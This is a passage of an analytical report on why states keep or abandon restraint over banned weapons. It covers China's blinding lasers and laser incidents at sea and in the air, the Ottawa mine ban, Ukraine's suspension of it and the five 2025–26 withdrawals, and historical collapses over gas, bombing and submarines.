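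On 9 December 2015 the Chinese military newspaper PLA Daily wrote that China had been updating its "blinding laser weapons". Another Chinese newspaper showed four models the same day. Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Military Using Blinding Laser Weapons* treated this as an apparent violation, and an American official called on all parties to uphold the Protocol. Popular Science's *Chinese Soldiers Have Laser Guns* pointed out that sensors on vehicles and aircraft were still lawful targets. The manufacturers advertised temporary blindness, lasting ten to sixty seconds for two models.

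The Chinese newspaper described the guns' main use as blinding targets at short range or damaging laser and night-vision equipment, which is the best evidence that they are a type of laser the Protocol forbids. But the Protocol allows a state to possess even a forbidden laser, so China would have violated it only by using or transferring one. The United States had no plans for similar rifles.

### Lasers at sea and in the air

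Since 2018 several governments have accused China or Russia of aiming lasers at their aircraft and ships. TWZ's *German Surveillance Plane Targeted By Chinese Warship's Laser In Red Sea* (2025) describes most of the Chinese cases in the table below. Friis's *Gray Zone Tactics Playbook* (2023) adds that Chinese dazzlers have temporarily blinded ships' crews. A British minister described the Russian case to Parliament (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

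| Date and place | Source of the laser, as alleged | Target | Reported injuries | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018, Djibouti | Chinese military personnel | US aircraft | Minor eye injuries to two pilots | Diplomatic protest; protective eyewear |
| February 2020, near Guam | Chinese destroyer | US patrol aircraft | None | Public protest |
| February 2022, north of Australia | Chinese warship | Australian patrol aircraft | None | Public condemnation |
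| February 2023, South China Sea | Chinese coast guard ship | Philippine coast guard ship | Temporary blindness | Public statement with images |
| July 2025, Red Sea | Chinese frigate | German surveillance aircraft | None confirmed | Summoned the Chinese ambassador; resumed flights |
| November 2025, near Britain | Russian research ship *Yantar* | British patrol aircraft | None | Kept watching the ship; widened rules of engagement |

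None of these governments has shown that the laser was designed to blind permanently. *China -outlaws of the sea*, a Philippine opinion column (Montalvan, 2023), argues that the 2023 incident broke Protocol IV. Establishing that would require evidence about the laser's design, and the Protocol would apply only if the incident took place in an armed conflict. According to Shephard Media's *USN shines a light on laser incident in Pacific*, the US Navy's 2020 complaint relied instead on a code of conduct for unplanned encounters at sea, which covers lasers that could harm people or equipment.

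China denied wrongdoing in that case. The beam was invisible, and only a sensor on the aircraft detected it. Such a beam can't dazzle anyone, but it can measure distance, disable a camera or burn a retina, and the Americans could not tell which of these the ship's crew intended.

Protective eyewear has been a common practical response. ABC News' *U.S. Pilots Must Now Wear Eye Protection* reports that American helicopter crews in Bosnia began wearing it in 1998 after lasers from the ground burned two airmen's eyes. None of the accusing governments announced that it would blind anyone in return. This fits the payoff table, because goggles reduce the harm and blinding a Chinese sailor would not. It would also fit a government that was trying to avoid a war over a laser.

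### Is low utility really the reason?

The best evidence for low utility comes from before the ban. By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on these weapons without fully fielding one. Human Rights Watch interviewed people deeply involved in the programmes and concluded that the military value was very limited. In a major battle, lasers would add little to long-range guided weapons. In smaller operations, they were too heavy, expensive and unreliable. A beam could stop a sniper only if it lined up exactly with his telescopic sight.

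Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban, so it had a reason to play down what armies would lose. It also listed legal worries and concern about blinding among the causes of delay. The army wanted 2,500 of the rifle-mounted lasers, so someone there expected a benefit. Still, the wider history of military lasers supports the argument that blinding lasers had low marginal utility. *The Pentagon wants to field laser weapons at scale within 3 years* (Keller, 2026) describes a push for high-energy lasers during waves of Iranian drone attacks, so armed forces are evidently willing to pay for lasers that do something they need.

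The ban may instead have lasted because it is narrow. The negotiators left out almost everything armies valued, so a commander who wants to stop a driver at a checkpoint or disable a camera has a lawful way to do it. American and British forces used dazzlers to stop drivers at checkpoints in Iraq and Afghanistan, and a ban that included dazzlers would probably have failed there. This helps explain why narrow bans last in general. Their members give up little, and those under pressure to break the ban can usually find a similar but lawful alternative.

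But the ban's narrow wording doesn't explain why the Pentagon cancelled the LCMS. Army lawyers had argued in 1994 that even a ban on weapons intended solely to blind would not affect the system, and Article 3 protects the use of lasers against optical equipment. The narrow wording also depended on blinding having little military value, because negotiators could ban it only if armies were willing to give it up.

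Stigma helps explain the cancellation. Press criticism, letters from Congress and the ICRC's comparison of blinding lasers with gas made the programme embarrassing, and nearly every government that spoke publicly in 1995 denied developing lasers primarily to blind. But the aversion was recent and uneven. American military lawyers had defended deliberate blinding as lawful, and Norinco had advertised eye injuries in a sales leaflet. Stigma probably made an unpromising weapon easier to cancel, but it was never tested against an army that badly wanted blinding lasers.

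### Better blind than dead?

Defenders of blinding lasers argued that it was strange to ban them while allowing soldiers to shoot each other. Most people would rather lose their sight than their life, and a blinded soldier can no longer fight. If an army would otherwise use lasers instead of bullets, the ban might lead to more deaths.

Human Rights Watch replied that armies would use blinding lasers together with lethal weapons. A blinded gunner is easier to kill, so lethal fire would probably follow the laser. The injury is also unusually lasting. Human Rights Watch estimated that half of the wounded in modern war return to duty within fifty days, whereas someone with a destroyed retina does not recover. The argument that lasers are more humane than bullets works best at a checkpoint, where the alternative is shooting a driver who may just be confused. A dazzler that works properly can be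 used there instead of a gun without causing permanent injury, and Protocol IV allows it.

### No proven defection

No public evidence establishes that any state has used a weapon forbidden by Article 1 since the Protocol came into force. Other states' restraint has therefore been tested by suspicious conduct at the edge of the rule, but not by a clear defection. The 2003 case in Korea might have been one, but the American government didn't know what laser was involved, so the case fails the condition that the restrained state must know of the defection.

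The low utility of blinding lasers is still a reason to expect restraint to survive a proven attack, as long as blinding remains a poor use of an army's money, but that may change. *Army Wants High-Energy Laser Weapons* (Trevithick, 2026) describes American plans to spread anti-drone lasers widely across the army. An army that already owned powerful lasers could use them to blind people without buying anything new, which would remove much of the cost that now favours abstaining.

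## Unconditional promises: anti-personnel mines

Unlike blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines offer many proven cases of defection to study. Armies and armed groups outside the Ottawa Convention have laid mines every year since it came into force in 1999. The convention's members promised not to use mines whatever their enemies did. None of them left for a quarter of a century, but five withdrew between December 2025 and February 2026.

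### A promise that an enemy cannot cancel

Most promises under the Geneva Protocol were conditional, but the Ottawa Convention binds its members whatever their enemies do. In the repeated game over gas, a conditional promise amounts to writing grim trigger or tit for tat into law. An unconditional promise commits a state to keep abstaining after its enemy has defected, which in that game earns it the worst payoff every month. A government would sensibly make such a promise only if it thought the payoffs for mines were different.

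A country that uses anti-personnel mines to stop an invasion lays most of them on its own land, where its own farmers and children may find them years later. Giving up mines spares those people whether or not the enemy gives them up too. An unconditional promise also makes accusations less dangerous, because it remains legally binding even if they are true. Under a conditional promise, any believable report of a violation is a reason to stop complying, and in the First World War both sides believed false reports about dum-dum bullets.

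Unconditional doesn't mean permanent, however. The promise binds a state only while it is a member, and members may leave.

### What the convention forbids and allows

By the mid-1990s, CCW talks had produced only modest limits on mines, because the states that used them most could block anything stronger. As Global Rift recounts, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments in October 1996 to return to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a complete ban.

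Article 1 of the Mine Ban Treaty commits each member "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines (text published by the UN Mine Action Service). Members also may not develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer them, or help anyone else to do so. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their mined land. The treaty doesn't allow reservations, so no member could keep a right to use mines if an enemy used them first, as Britain and France did with gas.

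A member can withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. The Swiss Federal Council emphasised this rule in *Switzerland submits objection to Ukraine's suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025).

The ban covers mines that explode because a person touches them or comes near. Anti-vehicle mines remain lawful. Under the Canadian act that implements the convention (Department of Justice Canada), this holds even if they have a device that sets them off when someone tampers with them. Mines that a soldier detonates by command are lawful too. Some designs, such as the Soviet MON-50, can go off either when a soldier triggers them or when somebody walks into a tripwire. Only the tripwire use is forbidden. The rule therefore depends on who sets off the weapon, a question that also arises with autonomous weapons.

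A member that has destroyed its stocks can't quickly reply in kind when an enemy lays mines, because it has none left except perhaps a few thousand kept for training. It has to decide whether to acquire mines again. Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025).

### Restraint while others laid mines

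Between mid-2024 and October 2025, armed groups laid mines in ten member countries, including Colombia, Nigeria and Mali. The ICBL did not identify new use by any of those ten governments. Each was keeping a rule that its enemy had never accepted, but this is weak evidence of restraint because mines would probably have been of little use to these governments. A small armed group gains from making roads dangerous, but a government usually needs those roads for its own convoys and wants farmers back in their fields.

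The United States refrained from using anti-personnel mines for years without promising to. President Bill Clinton was an early supporter of a ban, but the United States never joined the treaty, arguing that it still needed mines in Korea. But it had stopped exporting them in 1992, and *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that it made no new ones and used them only in a single incident in Afghanistan in 2002. It held back even though it had a stock of mines and insurgents in Afghanistan and Iraq were killing many American soldiers with improvised ones.

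Stigma may explain part of the American restraint. Global Rift argues that the convention made the weapon shameful and that even the major holdouts largely avoided it. That describes the United States better than Myanmar, whose army has laid mines every year since at least 1999. It is just as plausible that mines weren't useful, since an army patrolling among civilians has little use for a weapon that civilians can set off as easily as insurgents.

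Ukraine's conduct before 2022 is better evidence that restraint can survive a defection. Ukraine's foreign ministry says Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively since 2014. Ukraine could have responded in kind, because it had missed its 2010 deadline for destroying its stocks and still had millions of mines. They would presumably have helped it hold its long front line in the east. Yet it went on destroying them after the fighting began, including its last POM-2 tripwire mines in 2018, and the ICBL reports indications of Ukrainian use only from 2022 onward.

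If that record is right, Ukraine met all four conditions of the test for about eight years. Observers had limited access to the front, so they could have missed some mine use. Ukraine also depended on Western governments that supported the ban, and may have valued their good opinion more than the mines.

### Thailand accuses Cambodia

In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow treaty member, of laying mines. On 16 July a mine injured three Thai soldiers on a routine patrol near the Cambodian border. On 23 July another mine injured five more, one of whom lost a leg. Four days of intense fighting between the two countries followed, ending in a ceasefire on 28 July. Thailand said that the mines were newly laid and of a type it neither used nor kept. Cambodia replied that they were old and lay on Cambodian territory.

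Thailand used the convention's procedure for such disputes. On 24 July it asked the UN Secretary-General to obtain clarification from Cambodia under Article 8. It then briefed 40 diplomats in Geneva and sent further information in August. Cambodia replied in October. In the meantime the two governments had agreed to coordinate mine clearance along the border.

The physical evidence favours Thailand on how recently the mines were laid. A British mine expert judged from photographs that they had been in the ground for no more than a few months. He did not believe that floods had cleaned old mines and reburied them tidily. This doesn't establish who laid them. The ICBL's next report found evidence of new use in the border region but attributed it to unconfirmed actors, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

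The convention didn't prevent a border war, and its procedure had produced no agreed finding more than a year after the first explosion. But Thailand stayed in the convention and used its accusation to demand compliance, when under a conditional treaty it could have used it to justify laying mines. Thailand's restraint is only a partial test, because a member that has destroyed its stocks can't immediately lay mines in return.

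### Ukraine starts using mines

Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 brought the most widespread use of anti-personnel mines in decades. Russian forces have laid at least 13 types. One of them, the POM-3, has a seismic fuze, and markings on one delivery canister show that Russia made it in 2021. Russian drones have also dropped small blast mines in residential parts of Kherson.

Ukraine's restraint failed that year too. Rockets, each carrying 312 mines, scattered them around Russian positions in the occupied city of Izium, and Human Rights Watch counted at least eleven civilian casualties. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in March 2023 that Ukrainian forces had probably carried out such attacks. Ukraine promised to investigate, and told the convention's other members in 2024 and again in June 2025 that it was complying.

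By then the evidence had grown to include videos and posts by soldiers on both sides that showed Ukrainian drones dropping mines, some of them improvised and partly 3D-printed. The ICBL could not verify where each incident took place and says the scale of Ukrainian use is unclear. In April 2025 the deputy director of a Ukrainian demining organisation told Le Monde that "[m]oral considerations have no place when defending oneself."

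On 20 November 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would send Ukraine anti-personnel mines, and on 2 December it announced a second transfer. Both contradicted its June 2022 policy, which ruled out such transfers. In January 2025 a Ukrainian unit posted images of American artillery shells that each carry 36 mines. Ukraine had promised never to acquire anti-personnel mines, so it breached the convention by accepting the mines, even before anyone fired the shells.

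### Can a country suspend the ban?

Ukraine told the UN on 18 July 2025 that it was suspending the convention. Parliament had approved the suspension with 299 votes, according to the Ukrainian news site Babel, and it was to last until Russia's aggression completely stopped. Some newspapers called this a withdrawal, but a withdrawal would not have taken effect until the war was over. Any legal basis for using mines against the invasion therefore had to come from outside the convention.

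Ukraine's legal argument relied on Article 62 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state leave or suspend some treaties after a fundamental change of circumstances. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025) quotes the ministry as saying that the circumstances of Russia's invasion "could not have been foreseen" when Ukraine joined. The ministry also said that Russia's mass use of mines had created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor" and restricted Ukraine's right to defend itself. A draft law added that Ukraine had relied on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it.

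Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, in *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025), replied that Article 62 does not apply in armed conflict. The ICBL bases the same argument on Article 73 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. But Article 73 leaves the effect of war on treaties to other rules, so it weakens Ukraine's argument without showing that suspension is unlawful. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* adds that a treaty with no suspension clause remains in operation unless general treaty law provides a reason to suspend it.

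A better objection is that war is hardly an unforeseen circumstance for a treaty about weapons of war. Norwegian People's Aid, in *Ukraine remains bound by its obligations under the Anti-personnel Mine Ban Convention*, notes that the negotiators deliberately wrote the ban without exceptions. They also barred members from leaving during a war, which would have been pointless if a member could simply suspend the treaty instead.

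At least six members, including Norway, Switzerland and Colombia, formally objected. Ukraine stayed away when the members met in Geneva in December 2025. The others declared that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and asked Ukraine to keep engaging with them, but they imposed no penalty. Many of them were supporting Ukraine against Russia, and Norwegian People's Aid (2025) condemned Russia's mine use in the same speech in which it called the suspension illegal. The unconditional promise therefore remained law but no longer controlled what Ukraine's army did.

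### Five countries leave

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the convention. Finland's prime minister announced the same intention two weeks later. Three of the five countries had recent military advice that they didn't need the mines:

| Country | Earlier view of its armed forces | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | No current need to leave (December 2024) | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
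| Latvia | Opposed withdrawal (January 2024) | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | — | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Mines not a critical or necessary capability (June 2022) | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | — | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Their diplomats had given little warning. All five had regularly voted for the annual UN resolution supporting the convention. In October 2024 Finland joined the other Nordic countries in a statement reaffirming its commitment to the convention. That December the UN resolution received 173 votes in favor, the most since the annual votes began in 1997, and only Russia voted against it.

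The four ministers argued that the threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" over new weapons. All five countries had condemned Russia's use of mines, and the ministers did not claim that mines were harmless. Finland's prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare for changes in its security. The countries leaving the treaty essentially argued that a small country next to Russia shouldn't rule out in advance a weapon that might help it survive.

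The convention's defenders reply that governments made the promise for exactly this situation. Mines remain in the ground after the soldiers have gone, and if countries can abandon a rule whenever they feel threatened, they will abandon it in most wars. The president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, rejected the idea of a "safe" mine. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the exits risked weakening the protection of civilians. A group of 21 prominent supporters, including Axworthy, called the convention "a strategic imperative" as well as a moral duty.

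The two sides disagree partly about how well mines would work against a Russian attack. Many people would accept the danger to civilians if mines would save their country from occupation, but if mines would do little to stop an attack, the countries that left the treaty have accepted that danger for almost no benefit.

### How useful are the mines?

The classic study is *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, which the ICRC published in 1996. It examined 26 conflicts since 1940 and concluded that the harm anti-personnel mines did to people far outweighed their limited military value. Even large minefields had rarely decided the outcome of a campaign. The ICRC wanted a ban, but experienced officers endorsed the study's findings.

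The Latvian commander, Lieutenant General Leonīds Kalniņš, made much the same case in 2024. He said mines only slightly reinforce other barriers and don't work well against mechanised infantry or heavily armed units. He added that watching minefields around the clock would take many soldiers in peacetime, and that modern weapons could achieve the same effect or a stronger one. Kalniņš was responsible for defending a country next to Russia and had no obvious reason to play down a useful weapon. He also spoke after almost two years of war in Ukraine, so he could draw on much of its evidence.

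Both armies in Ukraine have used scarce drones and artillery shells to scatter anti-personnel mines, and some Ukrainian units have designed their own. Soldiers there evidently find the mines useful, although the aid charity Humanity & Inclusion says in *Ukraine announces departure from Ottawa Treaty* that many reports show they are no longer effective in modern warfare. Soldiers can overrate a weapon, but they seldom keep making one by hand under fire if it has no effect.

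The fighting had also changed, which weakens Kalniņš's point about mechanised infantry. When the United States announced its transfer in November 2024, its defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, explained that Russian soldiers were now leading attacks on foot, ahead of their vehicles. Anti-personnel mines are suited to defending against such attacks. In April 2025 a Ukrainian unit posted a video apparently showing its drones dropping them against Russian soldiers sneaking towards its positions. The Star's *Landmine casualties hit 4-year high, driven by conflicts in Syria, Myanmar* (2025) cited military analysts who thought Ukraine's decision could help slow Russian advances.

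Drones have also made mines easier to use, since nobody has to walk out and bury them. Mines can in turn immobilise a vehicle so that a drone can bomb it, as in a September 2024 incident described in a social media post that the ICBL cites. A Russian drone dropped 26 small blast mines on a Ukrainian road near dusk. A truck hit them that night and lost its tyres, so its crew abandoned it, and another drone bombed it the next day.

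The war doesn't show how much a country loses by giving up anti-personnel mines alone. Dense Russian minefields helped to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in the summer of 2023, but they contained many anti-vehicle mines, which every member of the convention may lay. Anti-personnel mines make such a field slower and more dangerous to clear on foot, though artillery and armed drones can partly do the same by attacking the clearance teams. The evidence from Ukraine suggests that the mines are modestly useful in a long war of infantry attacks, more so than the ICBL's member charities tend to acknowledge but less than the word "survival" implies.

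### Did Russia's defection drive the exits?

The five countries joined the ban knowing that Russia had never accepted it, and they stayed for three years after Russia began laying mines across Ukraine in 2022. If they had been practising reciprocity, the natural time to leave would have been then. They left because they wanted to be able to mine their own borders against an invasion, not to retaliate, and they would have had the same reason if Russia had never laid a mine.

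The rule against leaving the convention during a war helps explain why states left in peacetime. Suppose a government thinks war will come with probability p, mines would be worth V to it in a war, and leaving would do harm C to its reputation and its relations with allies. If it could leave after an attack, it would wait, because it would then suffer C only if war came. Waiting would be worth p(V − C), which is more than the pV − C it gets by leaving now.

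The convention removes the option of waiting. A government that intends to obey it must choose between leaving now, worth pV − C, and staying without mines, worth 0. It should leave if

p > C/V.

If V is 10 and C is 1, the threshold is 10 per cent. A government that puts the risk of war at 5 per cent stays, and one that puts it at 15 per cent leaves. If both think mines are only half as useful, the threshold rises to 20 per cent and both stay. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the drawback of the exit rule. By making it harder for a member to leave once it is at war, the rule gives a member that expects war a reason to leave early.

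The five governments could therefore have changed their minds about the danger, the mines or the consequences of leaving the treaty. Their statements suggest it was mostly the danger. The military assessments make a sudden change of mind about the mines less likely, since Estonia's commander had told parliament only three months before the joint recommendation that the country could defend itself successfully without leaving. Finland did finish a new review in March 2025, but it didn't publish the result.

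Leaving the treaty may also have become less politically risky, because four countries acting together attract less blame than one acting alone, and the United States had just supplied mines to Ukraine with few consequences. Donald Trump's return to the presidency in January 2025 had also increased European doubts about American protection, which would raise both the risk of war and the value of any weapon a country could make itself.

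Russia's invasion of Ukraine prompted nearly all of these withdrawals, and Abramson reports that the departing states gave it as their reason. They were responding to the growing threat that Russia might attack them, and its failure to keep the mine ban mattered mainly because of that threat.

### Production and casualties since the exits

On 2 December 2025, while the convention's members were meeting in Geneva, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new mine policy. As Abramson describes it, his memo cancelled the 2022 limits and removed the geographical restriction on American use. It also let combatant commanders decide when and where to use "non-persistent" mines, which are meant to become harmless after a time but are still banned by the convention. American restraint had rested on presidential decisions rather than a treaty, so one memo was enough to end it.

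Finland, Lithuania and Poland had said they would start making mines once they left the treaty. By November 2026 Poland and Finland were planning to produce millions, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026). *Landmine Monitor 2026* lists Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran as recent users, and none of the five states that withdrew. Those five no longer refrain from acquiring mines, but they have not yet had to decide whether to use them.

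The exits can't explain the high number of casualties in 2025, because the first three took effect only in the last week of the year. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports a 10 per cent increase for the year. Myanmar had the most casualties, with 1,891. Syria's rose by more than half to 1,602, mainly because people were returning to mined land after the fall of Assad's government. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) listed 275 for Ukraine, compared with 293 the year before. The 275 may have been revised upward since, as Myanmar's preliminary figure of 745 was.

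Low casualties in Ukraine so far are not very reassuring either. Ukrainian authorities reported in February 2026 that mines and other explosives may have contaminated about 132,000 square kilometres, more than a fifth of the country. Many people have not yet returned to that land, and Syria's experience suggests that casualties could rise when they do.

### Why most members stayed

The convention still has 162 members, including Lebanon, which joined as the five were leaving. Most of these members face little risk of invasion and so have no strong reason to want mines. Their continued membership is therefore weak evidence of what they would do under threat. Many have also seen the damage mines do. Thirty-two members still had mined land to clear in 2025, and some have been clearing theirs for more than twenty years.

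Lebanon joined the convention even though it has fought repeated wars with Israel, which remains outside it. A conditional promise would have given Lebanon nothing, since its main adversary had made no promise in return. An unconditional promise makes sense if Lebanon's aim is to protect its civilians from mines on its own soil, and perhaps to attract help with clearing them.

Norway is the closest comparison for the countries that left. It belongs to NATO, borders Russia and saw the same Russian conduct in Ukraine, but it stayed and formally objected to Ukraine's suspension. Mines would be less useful to Norway than to Finland, because its border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long and lies in the far north, while Finland's is more than 1,300. Norway would also lose more by leaving, because governments adopted the convention's text in Oslo and Norway has paid for mine clearance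 and campaigned for the ban ever since. Both differences gave Norway reason to stay, so we can't tell from its decision whether geography or commitment mattered more.

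## Which mechanism explains the difference between survival and collapse

Restraint with the four weapons could be explained by either the limited gain each offered most armies or the disgrace each carried. Comparing Norway with Finland leaves the same ambiguity. Cases in which restraint collapsed help to separate the two explanations.

### Three rules that collapsed

The Hague ban on gas broke down in the first year of the First World War. As Scharre and Lamberth recount, French troops threw tear gas grenades in August 1914. Germany fired 3,000 shells of a chemical irritant at British troops that October and 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian troops in January 1915. These attacks had little effect. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, German soldiers released 170 tons of chlorine from 5,730 canisters, killing or injuring 6,000 French troops. Britain and France protested, and Germany replied that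 the Hague Declaration banned only projectiles. In September Britain released chlorine from canisters at Loos, where the wind blew it back over British troops. Both sides were soon firing gas shells, which the Declaration plainly banned.

The gap in the wording gave Germany more of an excuse than a motive, since it had already fired chemical shells twice. Germany wanted to break a stalemate, and nobody yet knew how little gas would achieve. It also feared that France would use gas first, and mistaken American newspaper reports of a French poison shell may have strengthened that fear. Fear of enemy gas therefore encouraged Germany to act quickly in 1915, but in the Second World War it mostly gave armies a reason to hold off. By then they knew that gas had caused less than 1 per cent of the deaths in the previous war and had not decided its outcome.

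The rule against bombing cities eroded in stages. In September 1939 Roosevelt asked the belligerents to promise not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities if their opponents did the same. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany then bombed Warsaw, arguing that it was a defended city, but Hitler forbade his forces to start an air war with Britain. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,000 people in Rotterdam, though Allied newspapers reported 30,000 deaths. Britain responded by bombing railways, oil plants and factories in Germany, so inaccurately that it was in effect bombing the surrounding towns.

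On 24 August several German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin, Hitler threatened to "eradicate their cities", and the Blitz followed. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the collapse to accident, miscalculation and emotion. The mistake mattered so much because both air forces were already bombing targets in or near towns, so the British government could not easily tell whether the crews were lost or German policy had changed. The mistaken belief that Britain had used gas in the 1943 Kassel raid was easier to correct, because post-mortems were enough to show that it had not.

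Submarines could hardly follow the law of naval warfare, which required a warship to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and to see its crew to safety. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its only protection, and it had no room for another crew. German submarines followed the rule at first in 1914, but Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to fire on any submarine obviously pursuing them with hostile intent. Germany declared a war zone around the British Isles in February 1915 and announced unrestricted submarine warfare in January 1917. Governments reaffirmed the rule in 1930 and 1936. On 3 September 1939, Germany ordered its navy to obey it, but began making exceptions within weeks. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

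The bombing and submarine rules allowed a weapon against some targets and forbade it against others. A bomber crew or a submarine captain had to apply these rules at night, under fire and far from any superior, so governments could not be sure that their forces would comply. A ban on gas left much less room for error, because troops couldn't use gas unless headquarters supplied it. Such central control prevents accidents and unauthorised attacks, but this is useful only if the government wants to keep the rule. It didn't prevent gas attacks in 1915, because the German high command had decided to break the rule.

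Expected gain was high in all three failures. In 1915 gas seemed to offer a way out of the trenches, and submarines could cut off an island's supplies only by ignoring the rule. Bombing is a less clear case. Scharre and Lamberth think that leaders bombed cities mainly to retaliate and did not expect a quick surrender. But Britain had spent years building long-range bombers it could retaliate with, and its air force expected retaliation to work. The head of the air force, Hugh Trenchard, had claimed that bombing did twenty times more damage to morale than to material.

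### Compliance across a century of wars

Three failures are a small, hand-picked sample. The political scientist James Morrow looked for broader patterns in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) and the 2014 book *Order within Anarchy*. A 2009 draft of the book, *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, describes the method and results in detail.

Morrow's data cover the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Each observation is one state's conduct towards one enemy on one of nine issues, such as France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War. Researchers scored the severity and frequency of violations, each from 1 to 4. Morrow multiplied the two scores and grouped the results into four levels of compliance. Of 947 observations based on evidence, 41 per cent showed full compliance, 32 per cent high, 21 per cent low and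 6 per cent none.

He then estimated how a state's level of compliance varied with its enemy's, using a regression suited to ranked categories (an ordinal probit). Since each side influences the other, a simple correlation would exaggerate the effect, and he used a standard statistical correction for this, called an instrumental variable. The main findings were these:

- The two sides tended to behave alike. Their compliance differed by no more than one level in over 90 per cent of observations.
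- When both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, each responded more strongly to the other's violations, by between 28 and 162 per cent depending on the comparison.
- Ratification went with better conduct by democracies. It made little difference to other governments, except for some added deterrence when both sides had ratified.
- Replies came quickly. After one side's first violation, the other had about a five-in-six chance of committing its own within five days, and a 95 per cent chance within a month.

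Morrow also looked for states that behaved well while their enemy committed frequent, serious violations. In most of these cases, the well-behaved state had little ability to retaliate. He found only seven cases in which it had apparently chosen not to retaliate, all involving the treatment of wounded soldiers.

This is the best evidence that restraint seldom survives a serious defection, but Morrow had no full record of who did what in which order, so he couldn't show that the second side's violations were meant as retaliation. Two armies may instead both start killing prisoners because the fighting has become more desperate. He also found the worst combined records where only one side had ratified, and took this to imply that unilateral restraint "is not a good thing." That conclusion is too strong, because a government that refuses to ratify may already intend to break the rule, in which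 case its enemy's restraint didn't cause the bad record.

Of this report's four weapons, Morrow's nine issues include only gas, and his data end before the bans on blinding lasers and mines. Compliance was best for chemical and biological weapons and worst for the treatment of civilians. Morrow attributes this to opportunity, since any soldier can shoot a civilian but few can obtain gas. But he assumed that every state could have made chemical weapons, and counted a state as fully compliant if specialist histories mentioned no use. Many states may therefore have been counted as compliant when they had no chemical weapons to use.

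*Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) studied all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that countries that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions deliberately killed fewer civilians. It found none even for democracies, or for wars in which both sides belonged to the treaty.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Valentino and colleagues studied only the killing of civilians, the issue on which Morrow found the worst compliance. Civilians usually can't retaliate, and commanders can't watch every soldier, so reciprocity can do little to enforce a treaty that protects civilians. Morrow likewise found that ratification made little visible difference until he took the enemy's conduct into account. Neither study suggests that a signature alone will keep an army from responding to a violation.

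### Whether an enemy's violation changes public opinion

*A Clash of Norms?* (Chu, 2019) used a survey experiment to isolate how an enemy's violations affect Americans' support for treating prisoners of war humanely. It described the same war to everyone and randomly varied what the enemy had done. International law forbids abusing prisoners even if the enemy abuses its own captives, but support for humane treatment depended on the enemy's behaviour, most of all among people who believed that the United States had a legal duty to treat prisoners well. They seem to have thought that this duty depended on the enemy doing the same. This may help explain why so many people sympathised with Ukraine when it suspended the mine ban.

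In *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, Chilton (2015) found qualified support for the idea that democracies comply more when they expect the other side to do the same. Legal arguments can also affect public support for compliance. In a review of American experiments, Chilton and Linos report that arguments from international law or norms moved opinion towards compliance by 4 to 20 percentage points. Results in other countries were more mixed, and some studies found a backlash.

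Aversion to particular weapons is partly separate from these calculations. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) reports a January 2023 experiment in which 1,046 American adults judged hypothetical military strikes that varied randomly in weapon, expected civilian deaths and chance of success. Expected deaths mattered most, but people still preferred conventional weapons to chemical ones when the other features were the same. Some preferred a deadlier or less effective strike if it avoided a weapon they disliked. This is good evidence that stigma exists apart from fear of retaliation, but the experiment didn't test whether that stigma would survive an enemy's chemical attack.

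Answering a questionnaire is also much easier than deciding in wartime, and the questions can affect the answers. *Breaking Bad* found that asking Americans whether they would approve of war crimes left them with a poorer understanding of their country's obligations. Wartime polls avoid some of these problems. In October 1940, during the Blitz, the British public was still evenly split on whether bombing German civilians was moral, according to Bunk's *Defeating Death Only with Death*. Half the public still objected after the enemy's defection, but the government was already bombing German cities.

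### What makes a weapon easy to restrain

*Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009), by the legal scholar Sean Watts, argues that states still apply the law of war largely on condition of reciprocity. Watts also lists six features that make a weapon easier or harder to control. As Scharre and Lamberth summarise them, states resist limits on a weapon that is effective, is already in wide use, or causes wounds that military hospitals can treat with their usual methods. Notoriety makes a weapon easier to restrict. Novelty has a mixed record, and powerful states often try to restrict weapons that would disrupt the existing order, usually without success.

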